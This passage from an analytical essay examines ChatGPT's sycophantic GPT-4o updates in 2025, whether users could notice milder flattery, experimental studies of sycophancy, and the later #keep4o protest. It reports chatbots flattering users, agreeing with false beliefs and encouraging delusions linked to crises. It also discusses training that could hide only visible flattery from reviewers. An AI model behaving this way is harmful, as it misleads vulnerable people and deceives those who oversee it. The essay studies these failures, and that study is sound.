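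OpenAI had known about the tendency before the March version. Crouse recounts that in February, members of its model behaviour team told The Verge that they wanted to eliminate "empty praise" and make ChatGPT less of a "people pleaser". Altman later called the March update of GPT-4o too sycophantic, and the April update, which OpenAI began releasing two days after Crouse's article, was worse.

Users noticed the milder flattery, but it went uncorrected for four weeks. OpenAI has withdrawn an update faster than that. In June 2025 it rolled back a new version of o4-mini, a smaller model, less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected an increase in "content flags". In March and April OpenAI had no such count for flattery, and a few thousand upvotes on Reddit did not serve as a substitute.

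### The same version, described as balanced

On 29 April OpenAI told users that they were back on "an earlier version with more balanced behavior". That version probably was more balanced than the April update. But two days earlier Altman had criticized "the last couple of" updates, and OpenAI didn't say in the statement that the restored version was one of them. Although OpenAI added that it was still testing fixes, someone who read only the statement could easily have concluded that the flattery was mostly gone.

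Even without the statement, the restored version would have seemed better than it had in early April. If flattery opened 10% of replies in February, 20% under the March version and 60% under the April update, a user reading 20 replies from each would see on average 2 flattering openings, then 4, then 12, and 4 again after the rollback. The rise from 2 to 4 is about one and a half times the typical chance variation and is easy to overlook. The fall from 12 to 4 is more than three and a half times the chance variation, so most people would notice it. The March version may therefore seem slightly worse than February's when it first appears, but a clear relief when it replaces the April update.

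These numbers are invented, since OpenAI has published no rates for any of the versions. They show why user satisfaction after the rollback would be a poor measure of how much the restored model flattered people, because users were now comparing it with the worst version they had seen.

### Was ChatGPT fixed?

After the rollback, CNN's Anna Stewart asked ChatGPT whether it thought she was a god. It offered to explore the idea in a philosophical or metaphorical sense, but said that "no evidence supports that any human is an actual deity". Grok, xAI's chatbot, answered, "Nah, you're not a god".

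ChatGPT gave an acceptable answer, but the test was easy, since few replies would be more obviously sycophantic than agreeing that she was a god. CNN doesn't report how the April update would have answered it. A model could pass this test every time and still flatter people in less obvious ways, such as by telling a woman that a forgotten birthday is a good reason to miss her sister's wedding.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, had led the company's tests for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model could trick users into accepting insecure code or persuade them to vote a certain way. In a post on 8 May titled *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, he faulted OpenAI for not running the right tests and raised the possibility that preventing such misbehaviour is "way harder than today's world can manage".

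To answer the question in his title properly, someone would need to give the same prompts many times to the April update, the restored version and a version from before March. The prompts would have to cover ordinary plans and quarrels as well as absurd ones. Only OpenAI had all three versions and their system prompts. Outsiders could test the models the company made available, but this took time. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in early summer to test each other's public models for sycophancy and other traits. Anthropic's results appeared on 27 August in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025), after GPT-5 had replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default.

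Adler had warned Goldman that training might teach a model to avoid only obvious sycophancy. This could happen without anybody intending it, because reviewers can only mark down the flattery they recognize, so training reduces that kind and leaves the rest.

In a hypothetical batch of replies, 60 contain excessive praise and another 40 agree too readily with the user in a neutral tone. Reviewers recognize 90% of the excessive praise but only 20% of the undue agreement, and training removes whatever they recognize. That leaves six replies with excessive praise and 32 with undue agreement. Most users would conclude that the company had solved the problem because they now see a tenth as many compliments, even though undue agreement has fallen by only a fifth. The company would make the same mistake if its own figures came from the same reviewers.

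The warning applies to the further fixes OpenAI promised, which included changes to its "core training techniques". It doesn't apply to the rollback itself, because OpenAI restored old weights and did not retrain the model. The March version had not learned to hide flattery from people who were complaining about the April update. Sanmi Koyejo, who leads a research group on trustworthy AI at Stanford, told Goldman that a quick fix would not be enough and that fully addressing sycophancy would take more substantial changes to how companies develop and train models.

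Romero suspected that OpenAI wanted this outcome. He thought the company meant to fix "how blatant it was", not the flattery itself, because most people enjoy flattery that passes for honesty. His evidence for this is thin and rests partly on Altman's remark that the episode had "been interesting", which could mean almost anything. Going back to the March version fits his theory, but it also fits a company that needed a working replacement within a day and didn't want to lose its gains in coding. His point about users doesn't depend on OpenAI's motives. If people object only to flattery they can see through, a company that responds to objections will end up removing only that kind.

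### Crises that came to light later

The most serious reports about GPT-4o came from people who weren't annoyed by it. For example, the people who sent Altman enthusiastic emails in March had noticed the new behaviour but hadn't recognized it as a fault.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe several people whose strange beliefs ChatGPT encouraged during 2025. It told a young mother in Maine that she could talk to spirits in another dimension, and an accountant in New York that he was living in a simulated reality. It told a corporate recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a formula that would break the internet, and advised him to warn national security agencies. Some people were caught up in these conversations for a few hours, others for weeks or months.

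None of these replies was mild. A model's flattery can be mild on average but extreme in a few conversations, especially long ones in which each reply builds on the last. Most users would never see those conversations, and the people in them may be too involved to judge them well.

A long conversation can also persuade someone even if no single reply stands out. Suppose a man thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that his formula is a breakthrough, and he raises the odds by 10% after each encouraging reply. One reply makes almost no difference. After 100 replies, the odds have grown by a factor of 1.1^100, or nearly 14,000, and he thinks the chance is about 93%. He mistakenly treats each reply as new evidence. If the model would have encouraged him whether or not the formula worked, its replies are not evidence that it works, and he should still think the chance is 1 in 1,000.

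Conversations like these are too long and private to make good screenshots, so they came to light much more slowly than the flattery in April, mainly through emails, families and reporters. Georgetown Law wrote its July brief after an article by Hill about people whom ChatGPT's answers had sent "spiraling". In late November, Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that the Times had found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital, and three died.

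### What the cases establish

The Times's count shows that the crises happened during conversations with ChatGPT, but not that ChatGPT caused them. Some people may have already been becoming ill and talked to ChatGPT because of it. Cause is also unclear in a study that OpenAI ran with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2024. Among 981 people who used ChatGPT for a month, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Heavy use might have harmed them, or people who were struggling might have used it more.

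The lawsuits are allegations, and filing one doesn't prove what a model did or what effect it had. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who had died by suicide in April, sued OpenAI for wrongful death. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that ChatGPT periodically suggested a crisis hotline to him but also discouraged him from telling his family and gave him instructions in its final messages. OpenAI then acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. That acknowledgment is important, but it doesn't concern flattery, and it is not an admission that ChatGPT caused his death. By the end of November the company faced five wrongful-death suits. A court ruling on legal responsibility would not settle which version of a model was more sycophantic.

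Nobody can attribute all these cases to the March version. The emails to Altman arrived in March, but OpenAI didn't release that version until the 27th. Unless the emails all came in the last five days of the month, some must have been about an older model. Raine signed up in 2024 and began talking with ChatGPT about suicide in March, so his conversations may also have spanned more than one version. The April update is even less likely to have caused most of these cases, because OpenAI withdrew it within days. It can't account for a crisis that lasted weeks or months, although it could have made one worse.

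There is also no good figure for how common such crises were. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries put at 560,000 people. Some of them would have had these symptoms without using a chatbot. OpenAI would need to compare that rate across versions to learn whether the March version made things worse, but in the spring it was not yet looking for signs of distress. Altman said that serious problems affected "a very small percentage" of users in fragile states. Mental health professionals told the Times that this might understate the risk, since studies suggest that 5% to 15% of people could be prone to delusional thinking.

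The cases do show that OpenAI's usual sources of warning could miss a serious problem. Annoyed users got the April update withdrawn within a few days, but the people ChatGPT had convinced that they lived in a simulation weren't annoyed. Most of their stories became public only after OpenAI had restored the March version.

### Comparing strong flattery with mild

The two versions differed in more than the strength of their flattery, so strength may not fully explain why the stronger flattery caused an outcry within a weekend while the milder flattery lasted for months.

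Complaints were already building when the April update arrived. Romero describes about ten days of growing criticism, followed by a steep rise. Even after the rollback, eWeek wrote that the discussion had "reached a critical mass last week" and traced the problem to the March update. So some of that weekend's anger was probably left over from the March version. Without the April update, complaints might have kept growing until OpenAI had to deal with the March version in May. The four quiet weeks show only that milder flattery can last that long without a rollback.

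The outcry also included complaints about other models. The magazine Entrepreneur quotes Claire Vo, a chief product officer, saying "you really have to bully it to be critical", and presents this as a complaint about ChatGPT's new personality, but her post was about GPT-4.1, a separate model that OpenAI didn't add to ChatGPT until 14 May. Her complaint may still be valid, but it is evidence that people notice milder positivity when everyone is discussing the subject.

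The restored version may also have behaved differently than it had in early April. According to Goldman, the extracted system prompt with the instruction against flattery dates from after the rollback. If so, users got the old weights with new instructions, and the model may have flattered them less. OpenAI's release notes list only one more change to GPT-4o between the rollback and GPT-5, an instruction about generating images. That is weak evidence that nothing else changed, since OpenAI had admitted when it introduced an August 2024 update that it didn't know how to describe exactly how the replies were different.

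Finally, OpenAI had told users that they were back on a more balanced version. Those who took this to mean that the flattery was gone had less reason to look for it, and journalists had less to write about. This could have kept complaints down in May even if the model flattered people as much as it had in early April. Because of this announcement, the new system prompt and the memory of the April update, the second run of the March version is poor evidence about what users can detect.

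The first run is better evidence, because none of these three things had happened yet. OpenAI had said nothing to users about flattery in the new version, and users were comparing it with an older model that was probably less flattering. Some people noticed, including a few who complained that it agreed too readily, but the complaints with known dates come from the fourth week. A user who took the model's advice in the first week of April would have found little public warning against it.

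## What experiments show about noticing mild sycophancy

Complaints can't show what share of users noticed the flattery in the March version. In an experiment, researchers control how sycophantic a chatbot is and hear from every participant, including those who saw nothing wrong. But few have asked participants whether they noticed a difference. Most ask how good or trustworthy the replies seemed, and these ratings, like a thumbs-up, don't show whether anyone noticed the flattery.

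### Students with an agreeable chatbot

*Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of whether people notice sycophancy. The researchers gave 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning two faulty programs each to repair. One program predicted people's income and the other the quality of wine, and each contained four planted errors. The students wrote down what they thought was wrong, then had 10 to 15 minutes to improve the program with a chatbot's help. They used a different chatbot for each program, and nobody told them how the two differed.

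Before either chatbot replied, a separate model identified the student's mistaken beliefs and passed them on. One chatbot was instructed to go along with the student anyway, while the other had no such instructions and usually corrected the mistake. The researchers varied only agreement, not flattery. An outside expert in machine learning compared a small sample of replies to questions based on mistaken beliefs, and found the agreeable chatbot more validating in 77% of cases and the correcting one in 3%. Someone who knew the subject and saw both replies side by side could therefore usually tell them apart.

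On a scale from 0% (the faulty program) to 100% (fully repaired), the students improved their program by 49% on average with the correcting chatbot and by 5% with the agreeable one, even though they brought mistaken ideas to both at similar rates.

The students' ratings barely reflected this. The two chatbots did not differ significantly on helpfulness, reliability or enjoyment. The students did give the correcting chatbot higher marks for helping them consider alternatives, and felt that their program had improved more with it. Most didn't attribute the difference to the other chatbot's agreeing with them.

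In interviews afterwards, seven of the 24 students (29%) described a difference related to sycophancy, such as one chatbot being more agreeable or offering fewer alternatives. Five mentioned other differences, such as formatting or the depth of the explanations, and 12 noticed no difference. In their introduction, Bo and colleagues write that 71% detected no differences, but that figure includes the five who noticed other differences. The count also depends on how the researchers sorted the answers. They put under "tone" one student who had also said that the correcting chatbot "focuses more on the truth and reality". With only 24 students, the share of a larger group who would notice a difference related to sycophancy could plausibly be from 15% to 49%.

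Several students blamed themselves. One thought they had done badly with the agreeable chatbot because their questions were uninformed, and another thought it had offered no alternatives because they hadn't asked open-ended questions. Even a student who noticed that it "just validated my ideas" said the prompting might have been the cause. A ChatGPT user whose plan goes wrong could easily reason the same way.

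Knowing about sycophancy didn't help much either. When interviewers asked about everyday chatbot use, 12 students said chatbots gave inconsistent answers in order to agree with users, but only four of them had recognized the agreeable chatbot in the experiment. Three students said they treated an upbeat, agreeable tone as a warning that an answer might be wrong, and none of them had recognized the agreeable chatbot. The researchers had tried to keep the two chatbots alike in tone, so this cue was probably missing.

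Neither familiarity with machine learning nor frequent use of chatbots predicted which students noticed the sycophancy, though a group of 24 novices was too small to reveal anything but a strong effect. Frequent users did do better on one measure. Bo and colleagues asked the students before and after each session how confident they were in 12 statements about the program, and the agreeable chatbot worsened frequent users' answers less than other students'. Some habits, such as always asking for alternatives, may protect people who haven't noticed the sycophancy.

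### Verdicts on a quarrel

The students could at least see how well their program ran, but someone who asks for advice about a quarrel gets no score. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on how people judge sycophantic replies in that situation, with 2,405 participants in the United States.

In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Reddit users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, but the participants didn't know this. Each participant read one reply that either sided with the poster or said the poster was at fault. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight turns. The researchers had instructed the model to treat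 the person's conduct as either justified or unjustified.

Participants rated the sycophantic replies about 9% to 15% higher in quality than the critical ones. They also trusted the sycophantic model more and were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions. After the live conversations, people who talked with the sycophantic version rated how right they had been about one point higher on a seven-point scale, and were 10% less willing to try to repair the relationship.

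The evidence that people found the two kinds of reply equally objective is weaker. In the 2025 preprint of the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues used a language model to search participants' written impressions for remarks that the AI was objective, fair or unbiased. Such remarks appeared in 7% of impressions of the sycophantic version and 8% of those of the critical one, a difference that was not significant. Some people therefore described a chatbot as objective when it had instructions to take their side. But more than nine in ten people in each condition didn't mention objectivity, and the researchers call the analysis limited and exploratory.

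In one of the experiments with imagined disputes, Cheng and colleagues asked participants to rate the adviser's objectivity. Sycophancy had a stronger effect on the judgement of those who rated the adviser as more objective. Sycophancy may influence people most when they mistake it for an independent opinion, or participants may have rated the adviser as more objective because they liked the verdict.

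The same experiment tested whether it matters if people think a reply comes from an AI or a person. Participants trusted a reply less and rated its quality lower when they were told it came from an AI, but sycophantic replies influenced their judgement about equally in both cases. Distrusting chatbots in general apparently doesn't protect people from a reply that takes their side.

These experiments compared approval with disapproval, which limits what we can conclude from the ratings. The researchers had no neutral condition because participants often read "neutral" replies as approval. People unsurprisingly prefer a chatbot that approves of them to one that condemns them. In the live experiment, nobody had established who was in the wrong. A chatbot instructed to find fault with everyone will be unfair to some people, and the lower ratings they gave it may have been justified.

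The sycophantic side of the comparison was realistic, however. In the live experiment, the sycophantic version endorsed people's actions about as often as leading commercial models did. For the imagined disputes, the researchers used replies from the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, which came well before the March version. They chose disputes in which it sided with the poster, so the replies don't show how often it did so. But they do show that GPT-4o could already produce undue agreement that people rate highly, at a time when few users were complaining about it.

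### When compliments give the agreement away

Agreement doesn't always increase trust. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2025), 224 people discussed self-driving cars with one of four chatbots. Each chatbot either moved towards the participant's opinion or kept a balanced view, and either complimented the participant or stayed neutral in tone. If someone worried about safety, for example, the chatbot that agreed and gave compliments might call this "a very thoughtful concern" and say that it showed responsibility.

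Moving towards the participant's opinion made the chatbot seem more authentic and raised trust when its tone was neutral, but had the opposite effect when it also complimented the participant. Sun and Wang suggest that people accept one friendly signal without much thought, but suspect a motive when they see two together.

This fits the quarrel over the forgotten birthday. The woman may trust a reply more because it agrees with her that skipping the wedding is a reasonable boundary, but she may begin to question it if it also praises her extraordinary wisdom. A developer who removed the praise and left the agreement could therefore make people trust the model more without improving its advice.

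Overall, compliments raised trust because they made the chatbot feel more like someone present in the conversation. The experiment doesn't show that anyone detected sycophancy, since a participant could find a gushing reply insincere without realizing that the chatbot had adapted its opinion. People can also reasonably disagree about self-driving cars, so agreeing with a participant wasn't necessarily unwarranted.

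Cheng and colleagues found weak support for Sun and Wang's result. In one experiment they also varied whether the reply sounded warm and human or neutral and machine-like. The style made no significant difference to how right participants thought they themselves were, but sycophancy increased trust in the model's integrity less when the reply was warm. The support is weak because the effect was barely significant and warmth isn't the same as praise.

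People can also lose trust when a model agrees with a factual error. In *Flattering to Deceive* (2024), an experiment with 100 people, one group used a model that agreed with users' false beliefs even when it had identified them as false. This group trusted the model only 58% of the time during the task and said afterwards that they trusted it less than before, while trust rose in the comparison group. Participants may have recognized wrong answers without noticing the sycophancy. The students repairing programs didn't know the subject well enough to recognize wrong answers.

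### Does more sycophancy please people more?

An experiment needs more than two levels of sycophancy to show whether people keep liking it more as it increases or begin to object at some point. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini that differed only in their system prompts. The "objective" version was told to judge claims on their merits and hold its position unless the user gave a good reason to change it. The default version had no special instructions. The "soft" version looked for reasons why the user might be right and disagreed very gently, and the "hard" version put agreement ahead of accuracy.

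Before involving any participants, they tested all four versions on standard sets of prompts:

| Version | Affirmed the user | Accepted the user's assumptions | Cleared both sides of the same conflict | Correct answers after repeated pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 50% | 20% | 19% | 82% |
| Default | 78% | 50% | 25% | 60% |
| Soft | 94% | 59% | 41% | 45% |
| Hard | 94% | 72% | 63% | 9% |

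For the test in the fourth column, the model read one person's account of a conflict and then an account from the opposite side. It failed if it told both people they weren't in the wrong. For the last column, a simulated user kept challenging the model's answers and arguing for a wrong or different one.

In the first of two user studies, 200 people discussed stronger moderation on social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics with one of the versions and rated it on five-point scales. The objective version scored lowest for respect, averaging 3.66 against 4.47 for the hard version. The objective version also averaged 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the default version. Neither of the sycophantic versions differed significantly from the default.

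Approval therefore rose between the objective and the default version and then levelled off. The default version had the highest average satisfaction and trust, so approval may peak at a moderate level of sycophancy, but the differences beyond that level are small enough to be chance. With about 50 people per version, the study could easily have missed a difference of less than about 0.3 points. A company that tested each version on 5,000 people could detect a difference of about 0.03 points. So the result doesn't contradict the employees who said OpenAI's A/B test had favoured the more flattering candidate.

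Participants' ratings hardly changed between the soft and hard versions, although the share of conflicts in which the model cleared both sides rose from 41% to 63% and its accuracy under pressure fell from 45% to 9%. Participants had little chance to notice the difference, because the topics were matters of opinion and a discussion averaged only 3.4 exchanges, so the hard version rarely had to abandon a fact in front of them.

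In the second study, 198 people wrote two emails, one about receiving the wrong headphones and one about noisy neighbours. Each person then revised the drafts using feedback from one of the four versions. People who worked with the objective version added about 15 words on average, and those with the soft version added about seven. But the final emails didn't differ significantly in quality when another language model graded them. On a task this easy, too much encouragement did no measurable harm, so the writers couldn't have noticed it from a poor result.

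The effect on people's opinions was also hard to see. Participants changed their opinion rating in about 37% of the policy discussions, with no significant difference between versions. They became less confident in 14% of discussions with the objective version and 4% of those with the default, though this finding was less certain after correcting for the number of tests. Naveed and Fain also cite an experiment by Rathje and colleagues, in which sycophantic conversations about politics made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. Someone who feels surer after a conversation is unlikely to take that as a sign of flattery, since a good argument can have the same effect.

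System prompts are a crude way to set the amount of sycophancy. The soft and hard versions affirmed users equally often. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes a finer method for a related trait, relationship-seeking. The researchers wrote pairs of replies, one seeking a relationship with the user and one avoiding it, for situations ranging from factual questions to requests for emotional support. From these pairs they derived a steering vector, a direction like those that Vennemeyer and colleagues added to their models. Scaling the vector up or down made the trait stronger or weaker. Participants also couldn't easily talk the model out of the trait, as they might have if a prompt had set it.

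Relationship-seeking is an imperfect substitute for flattery. A chatbot could say how much it enjoys talking with the woman and still tell her that she will regret missing her sister's wedding, or it could approve her plan in one cold sentence. So even if people most liked moderate relationship-seeking, they might not prefer moderate praise. To find out when people notice flattery, researchers would have to increase praise alone in small steps and ask people at each step whether they had noticed it.

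### Praise and undue agreement, measured apart

Three of the measures in the table come from *ELEPHANT* (2025), which defines social sycophancy as protecting the user's "face" too much and tests models for it. "Face" is the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for the self-image a person wants to maintain in company. *ELEPHANT* scores five such behaviours separately and compares models with people. Affirming the user is the closest of the five to praise, though it also includes sympathy without a compliment. Accepting the user's assumptions and telling each side of a conflict that it is not at fault are closer to undue agreement.

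In the table, affirmation stops increasing before the less visible kinds of sycophancy do. The soft and hard versions both affirmed users in 94% of replies, but the hard version accepted more of users' assumptions and was more likely to tell both sides of a conflict that they had done nothing wrong. Someone who judged replies by how supportive they felt would have struggled to tell the two versions apart.

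Naveed and Fain also tested how easily each version changed its feedback on arguments, mathematical work and poems. When the user said "I really like" the work, the default version became more positive in 95% of the comparisons that had a clear result. The hard version did so in 90% and the objective version in 65%. By this measure the default was at least as sycophantic as the hard version, but it was far better at keeping to correct answers under pressure. A user who learned to discount its compliments would still not have known much about whether it would back down from a correct answer.

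Vennemeyer and colleagues found that praise, undue agreement and genuine agreement correspond to separate directions in a model's internal activity. When a model tells a user "you're right", that activity can differ depending on whether the user is right or the model is being sycophantic. A developer could in principle use the difference to detect undue agreement, but users can't, because they see the same words either way.

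The experiments provide more evidence about whether people notice undue agreement than about whether they notice praise. Fewer than a third of the students recognized agreement that came without flattery, and Sun and Wang's participants trusted it more than a balanced reply. No participant was asked whether they had noticed compliments that came without agreement, so the belief that people notice praise easily rests mostly on what users said in April 2025.

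### A rate from real conversations

Experimenters choose how often their chatbot flatters people. In ordinary use the rate is lower, at least for Claude. The Anthropic study mentioned earlier, which Willison (2026) quotes, found sycophancy in 9% of personal-guidance conversations, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

Anthropic used an automatic classifier to judge whether Claude was willing to push back in each conversation, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit, and spoke frankly regardless of what the person wanted to hear. The rates therefore combine excessive praise with undue agreement, and could include both conversations in which Claude called an ordinary plan inspired and ones in which it dropped a sound objection.

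Cheng and colleagues found that 11 models on average sided with the poster in 51% of disputes where Reddit users had blamed the poster. That figure isn't directly comparable with Claude's 9% rate of sycophancy in guidance conversations, because every one of the Reddit disputes called for some disagreement, while many people who ask Claude for guidance have sensible plans and deserve encouragement. If only one guidance conversation in five called for disagreement or criticism, and all the sycophancy occurred in those conversations, Claude would have been sycophantic in 45% of them.

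The rate of sycophancy also affects how far users can rely on their suspicions. Suppose someone recognizes 30% of sycophantic conversations and wrongly suspects 3% of the others. In 1,000 conversations at Anthropic's overall rate, they would correctly suspect 27 and wrongly suspect 27, so half of their suspicions would be mistaken. At the 25% rate for relationships, the same person would correctly suspect 75 and wrongly suspect 23, so only about a quarter would be mistaken. People seeking advice don't know the rate and have no obvious way to find out which of their suspicions were correct.

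### What carries over to April 2025

These results apply better to the March version than to the April update. Most of the experiments used ordinary levels of agreement or discussed subjects on which agreement was hard to fault. None tested whether participants noticed flattery as extreme as calling a joke business idea genius.

Most participants also had no baseline, since all but the students used only one version of a chatbot. In April, long-standing ChatGPT users could remember how the model had replied a week earlier, but this may have helped less than it seems, because the students used both chatbots within 90 minutes and most still missed the difference. The students switched tasks when they switched chatbots, so they could easily attribute the difference to the task. ChatGPT users also change subjects often, so remembering earlier replies probably helps most when the change in the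 model is large or the questions are similar.

Participants also worked alone, so they couldn't post a strange reply and learn that a stranger had received the same one, as users did in April. Romero, who needed others to point out the flattery, would have been counted among those who missed it in such an experiment. Cheng and colleagues told people in the live experiment whether their chatbot had been set to agree or disagree, but only after they had given their ratings. The researchers think people may like sycophancy less once somebody makes it visible. They could have tested this simply by asking for the same ratings again after the explanation.

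Finally, a session lasted 15 minutes, while people used the March version for weeks. In that time a user could have seen the same compliment on a good draft and a bad one, or followed some advice and found out how it went. They could also have grown used to the compliments and stopped noticing them. The late complaints about that version suggest that time helped some people notice, but such a short experiment can't show how many others got used to the compliments.

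## Why many users wanted the flattering model back

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o. This time the company had trained the model to be less sycophantic and had tested for sycophancy before the release. GPT-5 was less sycophantic by OpenAI's own measurements, but within hours users were demanding GPT-4o back.

### How OpenAI measured the reduction

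According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report released with the model, OpenAI scored the model's replies to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training. In April it had lacked a signal like this, one that didn't depend on users' approval.

OpenAI tested the result offline by giving the models a fixed set of messages that resembled real ones and could draw out a bad reply. GPT-4o scored 0.145 (lower is better), gpt-5-main, the version that answers most questions, scored 0.052, and the slower gpt-5-thinking scored 0.040. OpenAI also checked a random sample of replies from early A/B tests with real users. Sycophancy in that sample was 69% less common with gpt-5-main than with GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less common among paying users.

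OpenAI compared GPT-5 with the most recent GPT-4o, which was probably the March version that the rollback had restored, with its edited instructions. If so, the restored version scored nearly three times as sycophantic as GPT-5 in that test.

OpenAI called the live figures preliminary, and they show only the relative fall in sycophancy, not how common it was before or after. The company didn't explain what counted as sycophantic or whether praise and undue agreement had fallen equally. It had also used sycophancy scores both to train the model and then to evaluate it. If both scores detected compliments better than undue agreement, GPT-5 could have done well mainly by giving fewer compliments. Mowshowitz, who had criticized OpenAI for drawing too narrow a lesson from April, wrote in *GPT-5s Are Alive* that the sycophancy "still isn't great".

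A 69% fall in sycophantic replies might be hard for one user to notice. Suppose 12% of GPT-4o's replies were sycophantic. The fall would leave just under 4%, so someone reading 20 replies from each model would see an average of 2.4 sycophantic replies from GPT-4o and 0.7 from GPT-5. The difference is little more than one standard deviation. Yet many people disliked GPT-5's manner at once, so they were probably reacting mostly to something present in nearly every reply. OpenAI summarized the feedback by saying that GPT-5 "felt too formal".

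### The protest in August

OpenAI had misjudged how people felt about GPT-4o. During the GPT-5 launch demonstration, it asked the old model to write its own eulogy (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). Users who had lost access without warning were upset by the retirement. One student told Altman that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend" (Lai, 2026, *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*).

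Users organized on X under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI reversed course almost as fast as it had in April. Altman restored GPT-4o within five days, but only for paying subscribers, according to Clubic's *Pourquoi l'abandon de ChatGPT-4o par OpenAI crée un tollé* (2026). He also promised "plenty of notice" before any future retirement (TechBriefly, 2026).

OpenAI then made GPT-5 itself "warmer and friendlier". In a 15 August post reproduced in BGR's *AI Personality Changes*, Altman wrote that the "real solution" was to let users customize ChatGPT's style much more. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update* covered the backlash against the warmer version. OpenAI had hundreds of millions of users, so it could receive sincere complaints in the same week that a model was too cold and that it was too gushing.

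### The reasons people gave

Lai collected the English posts on X that used #keep4o between 6 and 14 August, which came to 1,482 posts from 381 accounts. Two researchers read all of them. About 27% of the posts expressed an attachment to the model as a companion or a source of support, about 13% described depending on it for work, and some did both.

Some complaints were about work. One person had used GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business and called its removal without notice "a huge blow to business". Others had spent months learning which prompts produced good results, and much of that effort was wasted when the model was removed. A novelist who ignored the model's compliments could still have lost useful help with their writing.

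Other people missed a companion. One user had named theirs Rui and wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Some said GPT-4o calmed them when they felt depressed, and one credited it with saving them from anxiety and depression. Nobody can verify these accounts from a post, but they describe a benefit users would want to keep even if the model never complimented them again.

Many also objected to how OpenAI had made the change. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," one wrote. Lai tested whether this objection shaped the protest by searching the posts for language about lost choice and about rights. Of the posts that mentioned lost choice, 27.7% also used language about rights, compared with 14.9% of other posts. The share was about half among the 31 posts with the strongest wording, such as "forced". Mentions of lost choice had no clear link with expressions of grief or betrayal. The study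 can't show cause, and its strongest result comes from only 31 posts, but it suggests that the way OpenAI removed the model was a separate grievance.

Wu's much larger study covers 61,846 posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026. About 40% of the posts with enough text to interpret gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing the changes to it. A post could count towards two reasons, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

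| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 37% |
| Interaction style and quality of replies | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28% |
| Wider public or ethical concerns | 25% |
| Personalized help and a shared working history | 11% |

Wu's categories don't include liking flattery. The second row could include some of it, because it covers naturalness, grasp of context and empathy, and someone who missed being told their ideas were brilliant might well have called this warmth. We therefore can't tell from the two studies how many protesters wanted the flattery, but most of the reasons they gave would make sense even for a model that never flattered anyone.

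The figures describe campaigners, who posted about ten times each on average, rather than GPT-4o's users in general. Wu also used GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the disputed model, to sort the posts. A preliminary check of the reasons given in 200 posts, using five models and one person, found moderate to good agreement on the main categories.

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical assessment of several GPT models, disputes the complaint that the newer models were less empathetic. It treats the protest as grief over a lost attachment rather than a rational judgement that the model had become less capable. Grief could explain many of the posts about companions. But a model can score as well as its predecessor on average and still be worse at helping one person write a novel, so the assessment can't show that everyone who missed GPT-4o was mistaken.

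Some of the people most attached to the model also understood it quite well. Clubic quotes a woman who grieved for her companion, Marko, even though she knew that the model mirrored her. Marko had reminded her that he came from her and was her reflection.

### A "Code Orange" over daily users

GPT-5, which users called cold, was safer than GPT-4o in some respects. Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford compared the two models in October 2025, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and gave advice suited to the condition. It still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

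OpenAI tried to combine this safety with the old model's appeal by switching models mid-conversation. In late September Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the system might pass a conversation to a different model when it turned sensitive or emotional, regardless of which model the user had selected. Someone who had paid to keep GPT-4o for emotional support could therefore lose it in those conversations. OpenAI said in its release notes that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked, but a user would first have to suspect a switch. About 21% of the posts in Wu's collection that made a specific demand opposed the switching and other changes to the model's behaviour.

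By mid-October Altman was ready to make ChatGPT friendlier again. He wrote that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues". That month Turley announced a "Code Orange" to all employees. Four employees told the Times that he described "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and said that the safer ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to the memo that set the goal of 5% more daily active users by year-end.

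A target for daily use could favour a sycophantic candidate, as the A/B test had in April, even though flattery isn't part of the goal and a company can also attract users with a faster or more capable model. A separate test that counts against sycophancy could prevent this. OpenAI now had one, but it isn't clear from the Times's account how much weight it carried against the target.

OpenAI released GPT-5.1 on 12 November. *GPT‑5.1* (2025) describes the model's most-used version as "now warmer". The company also expanded the choice of personalities it had promised in April. Axios' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* (2025) lists the earlier options as Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd, and the additions as Friendly, Efficient, Professional, Candid and Quirky. Users could later adjust warmth, enthusiasm and emoji separately.

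### GPT-4o's retirement

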